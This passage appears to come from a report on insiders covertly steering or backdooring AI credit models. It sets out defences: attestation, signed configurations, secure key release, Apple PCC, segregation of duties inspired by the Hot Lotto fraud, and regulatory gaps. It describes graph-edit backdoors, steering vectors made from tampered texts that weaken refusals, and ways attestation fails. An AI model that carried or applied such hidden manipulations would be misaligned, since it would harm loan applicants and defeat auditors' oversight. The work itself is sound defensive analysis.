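Some deployment formats store the computational graph, the sequence of operations that the software performs, in the model file alongside the weights. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) showed in *ShadowLogic* that someone can change a model's behaviour by editing the graph without changing the learned weights. A checksum of the weights would not detect such an edit. They recommend hashing or signing the whole graph, automatically comparing deployed graphs with stored baselines, and keeping a public registry of hashes for trusted models. An OMS signature over the complete files would reveal an edit to the graph made after signing, but not a change to the program that runs it.

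Measurement extends the protection to that program. As the machine starts, it hashes each component before running it and combines the result with those of the earlier components:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the hash of component i, mᵢ₋₁ is the measurement so far, and H is a hash function. As a toy version, let H multiply the earlier measurement by 10, add the new fingerprint and keep the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the operating system, serving software, model files and settings have the fingerprints 12, 30, 45 and 8. Starting from zero, the machine computes

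(10 × 0) + 12 = 12

(10 × 12) + 30 = 150, remainder 53

(10 × 53) + 45 = 575, remainder 90

(10 × 90) + 8 = 908, remainder 35

The final measurement is 35. If an insider changes the steering strength from 0 to 2, the settings get a different fingerprint, say 61, and the last line gives 961, with a remainder of 88 instead of 35. One number therefore covers the whole configuration. In this toy version, anyone could find another configuration that gives 35, but with a real hash function that is practically impossible.

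In remote attestation, the processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to its manufacturer, so the recipient can check that the measurement came from genuine hardware and not from a program imitating it.

A measurement taken at start-up is of little use if an administrator can alter the program's memory afterwards. Confidential computing addresses this by running the program in a protected area of memory that the machine's own administrators cannot read or change. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all sell hardware that supports it.

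### What each check would reveal

In the table, "prompt" means the institution's standing instructions to the model, not the application itself.

| Change | Signature on the weights only | Signature on all approved files, checked at loading | Attestation of the software only | Attestation of software, files and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Added adapter | Only if merged into the weights | Yes, if the loader rejects unlisted files | No | Yes |
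| Changed steering setting | No | Only if the setting is in a signed file | Only if the setting is part of the code | Yes |
| Altered serving code | No | Not reliably, because the altered code could skip the check | Yes | Yes |
| Changed prompt | No | Only if the prompt is in a signed file | Only if the prompt is part of the code | Yes |

The last column assumes that the measured software does not accept new settings while it runs. If an engineer can send a new value of α to the live server, the measurement taken at start-up will still match. Similarly, every hash in the DIB-Bench study matched after the researchers changed a setting that their manifest did not list.

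An institution can get the full coverage shown in the last column without measuring every file directly, by attesting serving software that loads only signed files and settings. A matching measurement then shows that the software enforces this rule, and the signatures show which files it accepted.

### One loan application on an attested server

Attestation can prevent a biased decision as well as reveal one, if the server needs a key to read the applications. Suppose a lender encrypts its loan applications and gives the decryption key to a key service, a small separate system outside the control of the engineers who run the model. The key service has a list of approved measurements, which in the toy example contains only 35. An application then goes through these steps:

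1. The server starts with the approved configuration and gets a measurement of 35. Inside its protected memory it creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. The key service sends the server a random number. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the server's public key and the random number, which stops anyone from reusing a report from before a change.
3. The key service checks the signature and finds 35 on its list. It encrypts the decryption key with the server's public key, so that only this server can use it, and sends it over.
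4. The branch sends the encrypted application. The server decrypts it, runs the model and returns the decision over an encrypted connection.

Suppose an engineer restarts the server with a steering strength of 2. The measurement is 88, which is not on the list, so the key service does not send the decryption key. The server cannot decrypt the next application, so the applicant gets no decision rather than a biased one. The key service records which machine requested the key and when, and alerts the auditors.

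The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls it "secure key release" when keys are provided only after such a check. Google Cloud offers business customers a similar arrangement, in which the customer's own software sends an encrypted prompt only after verifying the server's attestation.

The lender has to block some ways around the check. It must encrypt applications before engineers can reach them, or an engineer could feed the readable text to an unapproved server. The system that notifies applicants must also accept decisions only from an attested server. Otherwise an insider could send it a refusal that no model produced.

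### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a large system of this kind that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The customer's device performs the check. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in a public log can read it. Nobody can remove a release from the log without detection.

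Apple's staff have very little control over the servers while they are running, because the servers have no debugging tools and no remote shell for typing commands from another machine. The servers run only code on a list that Apple has signed, and a security chip loads the list in a way that prevents later changes. The model files have the same integrity protection as the code. If this description is accurate, an engineer could not attach a steering hook to a live server or load an unapproved adapter, although Apple does not discuss steering.

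A steering vector inside an approved release would run normally. Apple promises to publish the software of every release within 90 days of its log entry, so outside researchers could look for such a vector. By then, it might have been active for up to three months.

PCC also makes it hard to single out one person. The system that distributes requests receives no information about who sent them, and each device encrypts its request for only some of the servers. A lender could copy this design and assign applications to servers at random. If an insider compromised one of 20 servers, an application from the insider's friend would have a 5% chance of reaching it.

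In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers combine NVIDIA processors for AI, Intel processors with confidential computing, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software its devices trust. Its approach is to measure and publish every component, from the firmware (low-level software built into the hardware) to the applications. The new servers did not have all these protections at first, and Apple planned to add them gradually during a preview that summer. Apple's own servers have continued to run alongside them.

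Confidential computing for AI is also spreading to other hardware. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on the first version of Google's own AI chips to support it. A customer should still check what a "private" service promises. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner who distinguishes services that keep customers' data, services that delete it, and services whose operators can never see it. A promise to delete data does not stop the provider's engineers from steering the model.

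A lender could not copy PCC's record-keeping. Apple designed PCC for privacy, so it deletes each request after answering it and has no general-purpose logging, but a lender needs records to replay decisions and answer complaints. The lender's attested software would have to export an encrypted record of each decision, including the measurement and settings in force at the time. Such records appear to be rare. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif writes that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a specific model version, and proposes adding such signatures.

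### When the approver is the insider

A dishonest approver can sign a biased configuration, which will then pass every check. Someone could also steal an honest approver's key. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a leaked key lets attackers sign malicious files, and gives the SolarWinds hack as an example.

Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces the second risk by avoiding long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer proves their identity and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the certificate and signature in a public log. The stated aim is to stop a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it.

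The log exposes such a release only if someone compares the log with the releases the company meant to approve, and it does not prevent the release. A bank may also not want to publish every change to its lending model. OMS allows private Sigstore systems, but a private log is useful against insiders only if people outside the engineering team run it. Running one should now be easier because Sigstore has redesigned its log software to lower operating costs.

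Outside auditors can check the approval process. In Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over the system that prepares PCC servers for use, covering the year to April 2026. A bank could commission a similar audit and require a second person to approve each change.

These measures make a dishonest approval traceable, which matters most to an insider who expects to stay anonymous. They do not help if the approver signs something harmful in good faith.

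### Signed files that misbehave

A valid signature shows where a file came from and that it has not changed since it was signed. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

A steering file can be harmful even if its vector was calculated correctly. Aidakhmetov and colleagues considered a vector that comes with the example texts used to make it and a certificate that the calculation was correct. A user can repeat the calculation and get exactly the same vector, but someone may have tampered with the texts beforehand. In the researchers' tests, vectors made from tampered texts had the effects described on their labels but also weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests.

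Their defence removes the part of a vector that points in a known dangerous direction:

v' = v − (v·r)r

Here r is the dangerous direction, scaled to length 1. In the experiments, removing it from the vector undid about 82% of the extra harm without affecting the vector's normal function. But this removes only the direction the defender knows about. The vector in the toy loan decision was (0, 1, −1), and at a strength of 2 it lowered the approval margin by 1.2. If the lender considered (0, 1, 0) dangerous and removed it, (0, 0, −1) would remain and, at the same strength, would still lower the margin by 0.8.

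The lender therefore has to test the complete configuration before signing it, and can sign the test results too. The Coalition for Secure AI describes signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. A lender could attach the result of a matched-pair audit to the hash of the exact configuration that passed, and program its key service to reject any configuration without such a result. Changing α would change the hash, so the old audit would no longer apply. This would have caught the steering in the mortgage experiment, where Gemma passed an audit and then refused applicants after the researchers steered it.

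### Physical access and faulty hardware

Attestation depends on the processor keeping its signing key secret. In 2025, academic researchers extracted such a key from an Intel server processor by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. Someone with that key can sign a false report that an altered server matches the approved measurement.

Apple's threat model includes attackers with physical access. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch, and an outside observer monitors further checks when the server reaches the data centre. For PCC at Google, Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware. Wherever a compromised component could leak customers' data, it requires attestation based on at least two security systems from independent vendors, so stealing Intel's key alone would not be enough.

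For a bank, the danger depends on who has physical access to the servers. An engineer who deploys models usually has no reason to enter the data centre, and attaching equipment to a server is much riskier for an insider than editing a setting. If the bank rents confidential servers from a cloud company, its engineers have no physical access to the hardware, and the cloud company's technicians have less reason to care who gets a loan. A bank that runs its own servers should at least have different people deploy the models and handle the hardware.

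Attackers may not need physical access. Google Cloud disclosed a flaw in the firmware of Intel's confidential-computing technology in February 2026 and another affecting AMD's in April. In July, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) described a flaw in PCC's own code, for which Apple paid the finder $150,000. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) reports that a faulty start-up check let the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj write files with the highest privileges on a server and divert data about AI requests to his own machine.

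Attestation cannot reveal a flaw of this kind, because the flaw is in the approved software. But Apple had published that software and offered rewards for finding flaws, so outsiders had the means and a reason to look. A bank's private serving code gets no outside scrutiny unless the bank pays for it.

### Approving frequent updates

Fixing each of these flaws requires an update, and every update changes the measurement. If approval takes a week, the bank has to choose between running software with a known flaw and stopping its lending decisions. Under that pressure, staff may start approving everything, as Two Sigma did when it made parameter changes without reviewing the tickets.

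The bank can automate much of this work. When a new version of the serving software arrives, the bank's systems can check the supplier's signature, replay a fixed set of old applications and compare the decisions. A person then needs to review only the decisions that differ. The key service can accept both the old and new measurements for a few days, so the bank can update its servers one at a time.

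Settings that change often, such as steering strength, should be in their own small signed file. The bank would then measure and approve the serving software once, including its rule that it accepts only signed settings. A new steering strength would need a new signature but not a new approval of everything else.

Old settings files keep their valid signatures, so an insider could reload one. For example, if the bank strengthens a bias-reducing steering edit after an audit, an insider could restore the weaker file and it would still pass the signature check. To prevent this, each file needs a version number or an expiry date, and the software must reject anything older than the current version. The key service must also reject measurements of old software releases, or an insider could restart a server with a release that has a known flaw.

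## The Hot Lotto fraud and controls against insiders

Signatures and attestation can show that a server is running approved software, but people still have to write, approve and install that software. Eddie Tipton did much of this work for US state lotteries as information-security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for 33 states. He wrote the program that picked the winning numbers. Hidden code in it let him predict the results on a few dates each year, while the program worked properly on all other dates. His associates began winning jackpots in 2005, and investigators did not identify him until 2014.

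### Predictable numbers on three dates

As Forgrave explains in *The man who cracked the lottery*, the program was supposed to get an unpredictable seed for each draw from a reading of background radiation. A formula then turned the seed into winning numbers. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so anyone who knows the seed in advance can work out the result.

According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), Tipton's code replaced the seed only when the draw fell on the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, on a Wednesday or Saturday, and after 8 p.m. The code then calculated seeds from facts that Tipton knew, such as the name of the machine. In Hot Lotto, this cut the possible results from 10,939,383 to a few hundred, so an accomplice could buy a ticket for each.

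Wisconsin held its Megabucks draw twice a week. Between December 29, 2007 and December 29, 2010, four draws met the conditions, or about one in 80. The results of those four also looked normal. The winning numbers in the first were 7, 10, 35, 38, 45 and 49, which are as plausible as any other six, so a statistician who tallied years of results would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

A consultant proved the tampering in January 2016 by recreating the conditions of the four draws on the original machines. The machines produced the same winning numbers as in the actual draws. With nearly 14 million possible combinations, an untampered machine would almost never repeat a result. An untampered loan model, by contrast, should repeat its decisions, so a failure to repeat them is the warning sign.

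### Certification of a different file

The lottery association had submitted its code for outside verification, but the Wisconsin machines were running a different file, so even a sound verification would not have covered it. The consultant compared the two files eight years after the first rigged Wisconsin draw.

How the switch escaped notice is less certain. Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes, who claimed the 2007 Wisconsin jackpot, told investigators that Tipton had described preparing the altered program while an outside auditor monitored online. According to Rhodes, Tipton said the altered file had the same size and checksum (a short number computed from a file's contents) as the legitimate one. If this secondhand account from a co-defendant is accurate, a modern cryptographic hash would have made the match practically impossible, provided that someone other than Tipton computed it.

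The machines in Iowa had elaborate physical protection. *State of Iowa vs. Eddie Tipton* (Vaitheswaran, 2016), an appeal court opinion, describes a transparent case with two locks. The draw manager held one key and an outside audit firm held the other. Cameras covered the room, and officials flipped a coin before each draw to choose between two machines, but the coin flip gave no protection if both machines ran the same altered software.

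A jury convicted Tipton in 2015 after prosecutors argued that he had installed malicious software from a thumb drive in November 2010, when he entered the room to change the machines' clocks. Two other people were there but were not watching him. According to the state Supreme Court's opinion (*State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*, on FindLaw), the camera recorded only about one second of every minute that day, and colleagues testified that they relied on his expertise.

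The thumb-drive theory was wrong, according to Forgrave. Investigators found the hidden code in the program on the Wisconsin machines, which the state had kept in storage. They could not have found it on the Iowa machines, because the lottery routinely wiped machines when it retired them.

### The tips, the money and the sentence

Tipton was caught because of a ticket, not anything in the draws. Someone bought it at a Des Moines convenience store on December 23, 2010, and six days later it won $16.5 million. Lottery association employees were not allowed to play. Almost a year later, a Canadian lawyer claimed the prize but described the purchase wrongly. Then, about an hour before the deadline, a New York lawyer presented the ticket for a trust and would not say who had bought it. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay.

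Investigators released the store's video on October 9, 2014. Six days later they received a tip from an employee of the Maine lottery, who had recognised Tipton's voice. After the trial, a caller from Texas told the prosecutor that Tipton's brother had also won a lottery about ten years earlier. Investigators then looked for other suspicious winners, which led them to the machines in Wisconsin.

In June 2017 Tipton pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to one count of theft and one of computer crime, according to FOX6's *Ex-worker accused of rigging lottery pleads guilty to theft*. That month he also pleaded guilty in Iowa to ongoing criminal conduct. CNNMoney's *Ex-lottery worker who rigged winnings gets 25 years in prison* (2017) reports that the scheme involved seven tickets in five states and that he agreed to pay about $2.2 million in restitution. He claimed to have kept only $351,000, according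 to 3 News Now. He left prison on parole in July 2022, and The Gazette reported then that he was suing on the grounds that he had pleaded guilty under duress.

The state nearly lost its case over the largest jackpot because of the delay. Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* reports that the Iowa Supreme Court, in the same month as the guilty pleas, found that prosecutors had not acted diligently and dismissed the 2015 tampering conviction. A lender that discovers steering years later may likewise have lost both the evidence and the right to sue.

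### How occupational fraud comes to light

Tips expose more workplace fraud than any other method. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. The table shows how these cases were first detected, except for the 14% detected by other methods, such as confessions and accidental discovery.

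| Method | Share of cases | Median duration before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. The typical fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one.

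These figures are biased because each investigator described the largest case they had worked on, and undiscovered frauds are missing. The figure for automated monitoring is also low partly because many organisations lack it; only 49% of the victims analysed their data proactively.

Tips may be less useful against steering than against theft, because a customer can notice a missing payment but a refused applicant sees nothing unusual. The engineers who work on the same system are the people most likely to notice steering. At Two Sigma, employees reported the open database years before the firm acted. A lender therefore needs a channel that bypasses the engineering managers and reaches someone who can order an inspection.

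### What each control is for

Least privilege means giving people only the access their work requires. Tipton wrote the number-picking program, helped deliver and maintain the machines, and helped write security policies for ticket claims. Each task was reasonable for someone with his skills, but together they gave him control of the software and detailed knowledge of the checks on it. At a lender, an engineer who designs steering vectors needs access to a test system but not permission to change the live one.

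Segregation of duties divides a task so that no one person can make, approve and conceal a change. In an accounts department, for example, the person who issues payments does not also check the bank statement. The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario's *Gaming Device Control Programs* applies this principle to software: the people who certify a review of a gaming device's code must not have been directly involved in developing it. The Hot Lotto fraud shows that the division has to extend to installation, because an independent review does not protect against a developer who can install a different file afterwards.

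Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second person agrees, so a dishonest employee has to deceive or recruit someone. This works only if the second person examines the change. The two people in the draw room with Tipton satisfied a rule about who had to be present, but they were not checking his work. At Two Sigma, tickets for parameter changes did not require a second person to review them.

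Compulsory leave, often one or two weeks without access, puts someone else in the job. This exposes frauds that need constant attention, such as an account the thief has to adjust every day. In the ACFE cases, the median loss was $65,000 at organisations with compulsory leave or job rotation and $128,000 at those without, though organisations with these rules probably have other good controls too. Leave would not have stopped Tipton, whose code needed no upkeep and worked on dates when he was often on holiday. It would be similarly weak against a steering vector left on for months, unless the stand-in reinstalls the system from approved files. But it would interrupt an insider who switches steering on for chosen applicants.

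A log is good evidence only if the people it covers cannot edit it. The lender should send a copy of each entry, as it occurs, to a system that the model's administrators cannot change. The security staff should not be able to change it either, since Tipton was the security director. The lender should also keep an exact copy of any server it retires.

Reconciliation compares two records that different people keep. A company compares its own accounts with the bank's statement, because a thief who can alter one usually cannot alter the other. A lottery can likewise compare the installed program with the certified one. A lender can compare the settings on its live servers with the approved list every night. It can also compare the decisions in the model's log with the letters that applicants received.

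### Who may change a steering setting

The table applies these principles to a lender that runs its own model. The credit manager is responsible for lending policy, and the validator tests models but does not build them. Both must approve a change.

| Role | Propose | Approve | Deploy | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model engineer | Yes | No | No | Own proposals and their results |
| Credit manager | No | Yes, for the effect on lending | No | Test results and live settings |
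| Validator | No | Yes, after running the tests | No | Files, test results and live settings |
| Release engineer | No | No | Yes, if both approvers have signed | Live settings |
| Internal auditor | No | No | No | Everything, including the log |

If the servers accept only signed settings and internal audit runs the log, a dishonest model engineer would need help with most steps of a fraud.

| Step | Could the engineer do it alone? |
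|---|---|
| Propose a harmful vector under a harmless name | Yes |
| Build a vector from doctored example texts | Yes |
| Design a vector to pass the tests | Yes, if the engineer can see the test cases |
| Approve the proposal | No, both approvers would have to help |
| Put an unapproved setting on the live system | No, both approvers would have to sign it |
| Switch steering on for one applicant | No, because this is also a new setting |
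| Delete the record of a change | No, an internal auditor would have to help |

The engineer can still do everything that comes before approval, so the tests have to be good enough to catch a harmful proposal. The release engineer can also do some things alone, such as delay installing an approved bias correction.

Serving code needs the same division of roles. A few lines of code could apply an approved setting to the wrong applicants, or ignore it on certain dates. Tipton made this kind of change. The validator should therefore build the program from the reviewed source code, so that the code's author never supplies the finished file.

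### Collusion, emergencies and small teams

Separation of roles fails if enough people collude, and two or more people took part in 49% of the ACFE cases. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. But only about half the accomplices were fellow employees, and most of the others were vendors or customers. Tipton's known accomplices were his brother and friends outside the association. An applicant who bribed an engineer would also be an outsider and could not supply the missing approvals.

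Recruiting a colleague is also risky for the engineer, because the colleague may refuse and report the request, or may talk later, as Rhodes did. A lender can increase this risk by assigning validators at random, so the engineer cannot choose a friendly one.

Emergency access is a more ordinary weakness. If the model fails at night, someone has to be able to fix it without waiting for two signatures. The lender can allow that person only to restore the last approved configuration or send applications to human staff, since no emergency requires a new steering vector. The access should expire within hours and alert internal audit, and someone else should replay every decision made in the meantime. Without such limits, staff may start using the emergency route for routine work. Overriding existing controls was the main weakness in 19% of the ACFE cases.

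Small lenders may not have five people to fill the roles. In the same survey, 24% of victims with fewer than 100 employees had a reporting hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones, and 8% had compulsory leave or job rotation, compared with 32%. A lender with two engineers could let one propose changes and the other deploy them, have the credit manager approve the test results, and pay an outside firm to validate changes and keep the log. It could also decide not to use steering at all, which would simplify the nightly comparison.

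Approvals also take time. If a lender changes its settings twice a month and each of two reviewers spends four hours on every change, the reviews take 192 hours a year, or about five working weeks. That is reasonable for a system that decides on mortgages, especially if the lender fully reviews only the changes that affect decisions.

### Approving what a vector does

A reviewer who cannot tell what a vector does from its numbers would probably rely on the engineer's description, much as Tipton's colleagues relied on his expertise. The lender can avoid this by approving the vector's measured effects as well as the file.

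The validator runs a fixed set of past applications through the model with and without the proposed steering setting. Suppose the set has 2,000 applications and the model approves 540 of them without steering. An engineer proposes two vectors and describes both as reducing bias.

| | Refusals that became approvals | Approvals that became refusals | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 540 |
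| Vector A | 13 | 11 | 542 |
| Vector B | 7 | 89 | 458 |

A credit manager who knows nothing about activations can see that vector B needs an explanation. Vector A needs a closer look too, because its 11 new refusals might all be from one group. The results should therefore list changes by group, include a matched-pair audit, and show how far each applicant's approval margin moved. The approvers then sign the results together with the hash of the file.

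Even if a vector changes none of the 2,000 test decisions, the true rate could be as high as about 0.15%, or about four applicants a year for a lender with 2,800 annual applications. An engineer who knows the test cases could also look for a vector that leaves those decisions unchanged but alters decisions about other applicants. The validator should therefore keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, while keeping the rest fixed so that results can be compared across years.

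Neither set would catch code like Tipton's if the validator ran the tests on an ordinary day. The lender should ban settings that depend on the date, and test the complete system with its clock set to every day of the year. Testing 20 applications on each date takes 7,300 runs. If each run costs 1.5 cents, the same as a replay, the total is about $110. But hidden code could respond to something else, such as an applicant's postcode, and nobody can test every possible trigger in advance. The lender therefore also has to keep replaying real decisions after approval.

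## US bank guidance SR 26-2 and other rules on changes to decision models

Few rules require a bank or employer to adopt separate approvals, protected logs and replay, though it can choose to. The main US guidance on bank models, which bankers call SR 26-2 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter, does not cover language models. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued it together on April 17, 2026.

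### What SR 26-2 replaced

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces SR 11-7, which had shaped how US banks manage their models since April 2011. It also replaces a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk management and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

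The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It is advisory even for the largest banks, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, regulators can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who found an open parameter database like Two Sigma's would have to argue that it was unsafe, not just that it departed from the guidance.

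### Validation, monitoring and change control

Under SR 26-2, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. In urgent cases, it can use the model before validation if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely. Validators examine the model's design and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. For a lending model, that comparison cannot cover refused applicants, because they received no loan to repay.

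The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get things changed. The employees who warned Two Sigma about its database evidently lacked that standing, although they had the expertise.

After approval, the bank monitors whether the model still performs as expected. The guidance lists the reasons it might not: changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, the relevance of data, or market conditions. Monitoring might reveal a steered model's odd results, but because the list doesn't include tampering, staff would probably look for an economic cause first.

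SR 26-2 covers change control in less detail than the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, issued in 2011. SR 11-7 advised banks to ensure that only approved people could alter a model's code, and to log every change so that auditors could check it. SR 26-2 has no such passage and treats changes mainly as one factor in how often a bank should validate its models. However, the SR 11-7 passage covered only code, and left out the settings that the code reads.

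The advice on vendors is more useful. It covers data and parameter values from outside suppliers as well as complete models, and calls for banks to document, justify and evaluate any adjustment they make to a vendor's model. If the guidance applied to the model, a steering vector that a bank downloaded or added to a bought model would fit these descriptions well.

### The exclusion of generative AI

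SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI. Agentic AI can take actions, such as sending a payment, as well as produce text. In a footnote, the regulators call both kinds "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". Other kinds of AI remain covered. The regulators leave each bank to decide on suitable controls for whatever the guidance excludes.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI but does not define it, so it is unclear exactly which models are excluded. Gemma is a generative model by design, so the exclusion more naturally covers it, even though it could answer only A or B in the Bank of England researchers' experiment, like an ordinary classifier. If a lender uses a language model only to extract signals from free text and feeds them into a conventional scoring model, the language model is outside the guidance and the scoring model is inside it.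 The scoring model's validators should question the quality of its inputs, which could lead them to examine the language model.

The OCC said in April that the three agencies would ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". More than seven months later, they do not appear to have published the request.

The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework, issued in November following an executive order, names credit decisions among the uses it covers. Examiners are to judge a system by how much authority it has and the consequences of failure, not by how sophisticated it is.

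Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists several of the framework's suggestions that are relevant to steering, including a complete inventory of AI uses, approval at important stages, protection of model integrity, and fresh documentation after a material change. Monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could do serious harm. A lender needs to monitor such rare events to catch steering aimed at a few applicants. But Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards. A bank could also decide for itself that moving α from 0 to 2 was not a material change, and that label would determine how much scrutiny the change received, as at Two Sigma.

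*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a June Reuters report that regulators now raise AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. An examiner's request for the history of a bank's steering settings may do more good than a general principle, because the bank then has to produce that history.

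### Fair-lending law after the 2026 changes

The laws that do bind lenders mostly concern how they treat applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies it through Regulation B.

For decades Regulation B recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from an apparently neutral practice, whether or not the lender intended it. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule published on April 22, 2026 removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 21. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation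 B* (2026), the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules.

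The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over the new Regulation B on October 29, according to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* mentions another suit in Washington, DC. The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to overturn New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

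That argument could also apply to authorised steering. Affine concept editing, the method that nearly eliminated Mistral's racial gap in hiring, uses a direction built from racial descriptions. Somebody might call the correction itself race-conscious, so a lender that used it would want legal advice as well as a validator's report.

For insider misuse, the change to Regulation B affects what an applicant must prove more than what a lender may do. Deliberately steering a model against Black applicants is disparate treatment, which ECOA still forbids. Under the old rule, an applicant could start from the gap in approvals, but the new rule requires evidence that somebody meant to cause it. The best evidence would be the steering vector, the examples someone used to build it, and a log showing who switched it on. A lender that keeps none of these records is therefore harder to sue under ECOA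 than one that keeps them all.

### Reasons for refusal

Regulation B also requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The 2026 amendments changed other parts of the regulation but not this duty to explain refusals.

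A steered model makes those notices unreliable. If a vector changed the decision and the letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason, that reason is probably wrong, although nobody who wrote or signed the letter knew. The applicant cannot check it, and the explanations in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment suggest that a bank cannot verify a reason just by asking the model to explain its decision.

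### Security and internal-control rules

Rules on information security come closer to requiring the controls that would stop an insider. Under the federal information security guidelines, banks are to consider segregation of duties for employees with access to customer information, procedures to keep system changes consistent with the security programme, and monitoring for attacks. Regulators can enforce these guidelines, unlike SR 26-2.

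Many US mortgage lenders are not banks and follow the FTC's Safeguards Rule instead. It requires change management procedures, and controls that log what authorised users, including insiders, do and detect when they tamper with customer information. But both sets of rules protect customer information, and a steering vector changes what a model does with an application without changing the application itself. A regulator could reasonably argue that the rules still apply because the serving stack is part of the system that holds the data, though a lender could answer that no customer's record was touched.

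Banks must also have internal controls suited to their size and activities. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed on US exchanges to have controls over financial reporting, but a few hundred wrongful refusals would rarely be enough to distort the accounts.

Incident reporting has a similar limit. Banks must tell regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, 2026). The rule targets incidents that disrupt a bank's operations, but a bank with a steered model would keep operating normally. If a vendor's employee did the steering, the bank would depend on its contract with the vendor to find out about it. The agencies are rewriting their guidance on vendors, but the new version was still a proposal in mid-November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

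### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, or that filter and rank job applicants, as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Most systems already in use by then will come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly.

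Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must automatically record events over its lifetime, including events that help identify risks or a substantial modification. The organisation using the system must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring proof of what was running. But the Act does not list which settings a log must contain, so a developer could record every application and decision without recording the steering strength, α.

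The Act also requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it. This would help if a model behaved strangely, but a supervisor could not tell which of a steered model's refusals to override without a trusted copy to compare it with.

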